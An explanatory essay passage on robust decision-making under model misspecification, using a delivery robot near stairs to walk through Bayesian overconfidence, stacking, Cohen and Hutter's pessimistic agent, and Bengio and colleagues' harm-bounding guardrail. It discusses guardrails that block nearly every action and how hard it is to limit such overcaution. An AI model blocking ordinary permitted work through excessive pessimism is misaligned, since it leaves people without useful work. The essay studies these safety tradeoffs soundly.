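- The floor is dry.
- The floor is wet.
- μ is 0.6 on a dry floor and 0.2 on a wet one.
- The stairs are 3 m away.

The two maximal consistent subsets each contain the last two statements and one of the claims about wetness. A cautious robot accepts only what follows from both. It can conclude that μ is at least 0.2 and that a stop from 1 m/s will end well before the stairs, but not that the floor is dry. This is the worst-case rule in logical form. It takes a lot of computation when there are many conflicts, since 20 independent conflicts of this kind produce about a million subsets.

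Both tools handle statements that contradict one another, but not false statements that nothing contradicts. For example, if the drink has lowered μ to 0.1, both subsets still imply that μ is at least 0.2, which is wrong.

### When every model is wrong

On the spilled drink, the robot takes 51 cm to stop from 1 m/s in the brake test, which neither source predicted. With 3 cm of scatter, that is 8.5 standard deviations from the wet-floor prediction and 14 from the dry-floor one. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability by how likely that model made the result, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, so it only compares the models with each other. The odds shift towards the wet-floor value, μ = 0.2, by a factor of about 10²⁸, and the robot becomes practically certain of a value twice the true one. It then approaches the stairs at 1.77 m/s and falls.

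Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, explain when this happens. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's prediction by the model's probability given the data. It is appropriate if the true model is on the list. If it is not, the weights eventually settle on the single model closest to the truth, however far away that model is. For models with no adjustable parameters, the odds after n independent observations are on average

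$$\log\frac{p(M_1 \mid \text{data})}{p(M_2 \mid \text{data})} = \log\frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)} + n\,(D_2 - D_1),$$

where $D_k$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse model k predicts each observation than the truth would. Only the difference between the two divergences counts, so two terrible models produce the same certainty as two good ones.

The odds become extreme even if both models are equally wrong, because chance fluctuations in the log odds grow in proportion to √n, where n is the number of observations. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show this with a fair coin and two false models, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. If 510 of 1,000 tosses come up heads, the second model has a posterior probability of 99.97 per cent. One of the two models reaches a posterior probability above 99 per cent in about 73 per cent of experiments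 with 1,000 tosses, and in 99 per cent of those with a million.

If one model is slightly less wrong, it eventually receives almost all the probability, but the robot may have to act before then. Yang and Zhu changed one model's value from 0.4 to 0.42, making it slightly more accurate than the other. After 1,000 tosses, the worse model still had a probability above 99 per cent in 14.8 per cent of experiments. This false certainty arises only when the models err in opposite directions, as the map and the camera do if the floor is merely damp. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same pattern in published work from macroeconomics and neuroscience, where one model received almost all the probability although other measures of fit showed little difference.

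*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites the view that averaging models can predict better than selecting any single one when all of them are wrong, because a mixture can approximate a truth that none of them captures. This advantage lasts only while the weights remain spread across several models.

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights $w_k$ for how well the mixture predicts instead of treating them as probabilities that a model is true:

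$$\max_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sum_k w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

In stacking, each model predicts each observation $y_i$ from all the others, $y_{-i}$, so it gets no credit for memorising $y_i$. If a robot has one model for a floor that is always dry and one for a floor that is always wet, but the floor is actually wet one time in ten, Bayesian averaging gives nearly all the weight to the dry model after 100 brake tests. Stacking gives about 90 per cent to the dry model and 10 per cent to the wet one, so the combined prediction still includes an occasional long slide. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) applies stacking to models written by a language model, where there is no reason to expect that any of them is true.

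But stacking can't produce a prediction that none of the models makes. No mixture of μ = 0.6 and μ = 0.2 predicts the long slide on the spilled drink. The robot therefore has to check how well its best model fits in absolute terms. If a result is 8.5 standard deviations from that model's prediction, the robot should stop and treat all the models as suspect, whatever their relative odds.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

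A robot can also guard against error by carrying a very large set of models and planning for the worst plausible one. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that does this. It ranks its world models by probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction β of the total. Then it picks the policy with the best worst-case value in that set:

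$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward of policy π if world model ν is right.

Suppose the delivery robot gives μ = 0.6 a probability of 70 per cent, μ = 0.2 a probability of 27 per cent and μ = 0.1 a probability of 3 per cent. With β = 0.95, the first two values are enough, so if falls carry a very large penalty, the robot will approach at up to 1.77 m/s. With β = 0.98, it must include μ = 0.1, and the limit drops to 1.25 m/s.

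A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person or an existing safe policy. Before each action, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses the action if the agent's worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

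Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E of limited computational complexity, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w},$$

where w is the initial probability of the true world model and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of it in advance.

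The proof uses a twin of the true world model that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. The two predict the same observations before E, so the twin's probability stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the twin is always in the set. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

The required β can be very close to 1. If $c_E w$ is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee needs β = 0.99999, and β = 0.95 gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period could raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. The mentor can still cause the event, so the result protects the robot from the stairwell only if the person with the joystick avoids it too.

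The proof only partly solves the problem that every model may be wrong, because it requires the set of models to include the true world with positive probability. Cohen and Hutter meet that condition with an enormous set, such as every world that a computer program can simulate. Calculating probabilities over such a set is intractable, and they offer the agent as a template for practical approximations. A robot that considers only three values of μ can do all the calculations, but the guarantee no longer applies.

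### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail that blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. The paper assumes that one of the robot's theories is right, but nobody knows which. Going with the majority of theories can be a mistake, because the right one may be in the minority. The highest estimate from any theory is a safe upper bound on the probability of harm, but it may come from an implausible theory, so the guardrail should count only theories that are reasonably probable.

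They put a theory on the committee if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. With the three friction values above, μ = 0.1 has 3 per cent of the total, so it is included if α is 0.02 and left out if α is 0.05. Write $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$ for the committee, H for harm, x for the situation and proposed action, D for the data so far and τ* for the true theory. If α is less than δ times the initial probability of τ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ

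$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_\alpha} P(H \mid x, \tau, D)$$

at every step and for every action. This holds even if the robot's behaviour changes what data it collects. If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can eventually use a single theory, the one with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. That result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and a learning robot rarely meets the condition, since its policy keeps changing.

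Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated device that offered a choice of ten actions. Each action had ten features, and a hidden vector determined which features earned a reward. At first, the agent considered all 1,024 possible vectors equally likely. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the device exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes.

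With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as simple averaging over all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A 95 per cent guarantee requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is in the range where the guardrail is overcautious.

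The experiment doesn't show an advantage for the worst-case rule, but it was the best possible case for averaging, because the researchers drew the hidden vector from exactly the distribution that the agent assumed. A robot with an outdated map makes assumptions that no longer match its surroundings.

The limit on harm matters as much as the rule. Even a guardrail given the true theory had a high death rate when it allowed actions with up to a 10 per cent chance of harm. Over 25 actions at that limit, the chance of at least one explosion is 93 per cent. A delivery robot making ten decisions a second at the same limit would reach the same risk in 2.5 seconds.

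These bounds also assume that the set of theories includes the true one. Bengio and colleagues note that if it doesn't, the probability concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as in the coin example. A theory can be close on average and still be wrong about harm if harm is rare. Bengio and colleagues also list the approximation errors of neural networks as an open problem, since a real robot would have to estimate all these probabilities.

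### Looking for the missing concept

Neither method adds a model that is missing from the set. The surprising 51 cm stop shows the robot that something is missing, and the robot then has to work out what. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) presents an agent that searches for such gaps. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions.

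The agent uses the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to write its world model as a Python program. It checks the program against every step recorded so far and rewrites it after a wrong prediction. It also keeps written notes on unproven ideas, and it counts the effects of each action on each type of object in each context. If effect e occurred C(e) times in n trials and there are m known effects, the agent estimates its probability and the remaining uncertainty η as

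$$\hat q(e) = \frac{1 + C(e)}{m + n}, \qquad \eta = \frac{H(\hat q)}{\log m}.$$

The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Mixed results therefore suggest that the agent has overlooked a difference. Suppose a player's piece moves on six of ten attempts to go right and stays put on the other four. With two known effects, the uncertainty η is 0.98. If the agent adds the property "a wall is in the way", the results separate into six moves and four blocked attempts, and the average η falls to 0.59. Mixed results can also mean that the agent has grouped two kinds of object, such as movable blocks and fixed walls, into one type. The agent focuses on groups with many trials and high uncertainty, and tries actions that could reveal the missing distinction.

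The researchers ran the agent on the 25 public games with and without this guidance. The score measures efficiency relative to human players:

| Agent | Score | Levels completed | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With guidance | 78.4% | 160 of 183 | 20 of 25 |
| Without guidance | 58.2% | 126 of 183 | 12 of 25 |

Most of the gain came from discovering rules that the other version never found. In a comparison limited to 400 actions per game, sometimes exploring random objects lowered the score to 39.5 per cent, from 53.0 per cent with neither form of exploration. The version with guided exploration scored 66.0 per cent.

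This is good evidence that looking for missing distinctions helps an agent learn unfamiliar rules. A floor is a harder case because stops from the same speed vary by a few centimetres even if the model includes every relevant variable, so mixed results don't prove that the robot has overlooked one. Courtis and colleagues say that their method would need major extensions to handle random or continuous environments, and that a model's agreement with past data doesn't guarantee that it is right about objects the agent has never visited. A single game could use up to 2 billion tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

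The experiment had no safety limit either. An agent in a game can investigate an unexplained event by repeating the action that caused it, but a robot investigating unexplained slips this way would have to limit itself to tests like the one at 1 m/s.

### The objection that worst-case rules cause paralysis

A robot that took every conceivable model seriously would never leave its charging station, because some model predicts disaster for any action it could take. Some evidence supports this worry. The guardrail with a very small α blocked nearly everything, and Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Albrecht and Stone (2018) point out in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that, in games such as chess, planning against a perfect opponent gives up gains that are available against a real one with known weaknesses.

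One reply is to consider the worst case only among plausible models, which is the purpose of β and α. This helps, but their values are hard to choose. An overly cautious value stops the robot from acting, but relaxing it too far excludes the model the robot needed to avoid harm. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit overcaution.

Cohen and Hutter reply that their agent at least matches its mentor in the long run, so pessimism doesn't stop it from being useful. The agent can even do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. But the theorem doesn't bound how long the agent takes to match its mentor. It also assumes that a mentor is available whenever the agent asks, so a robot in an empty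 building at night may have to wait until morning.

Safe tests are a more practical way to limit the robot's caution. If it brakes from 1 m/s and stops in 8.5 cm, it can rule out μ = 0.2 and drive faster after that one test. It can also assume the worst case only for falls and use ordinary averages for everything else, such as choosing the quicker corridor.

Some pessimistic models survive every safe test, though. One such model might predict that this floor behaves exactly like dry vinyl up to 1.77 m/s and that the robot tips over when it brakes from any higher speed. This is a twin of the kind in Cohen and Hutter's proof, and braking from lower speeds can't refute it. If the robot dismisses all such twins as improbable, it loses its protection against unprecedented accidents. An engineer can refute this particular model by putting a mat in front of the stairs, driving the robot at 2.5 m/s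 and braking.
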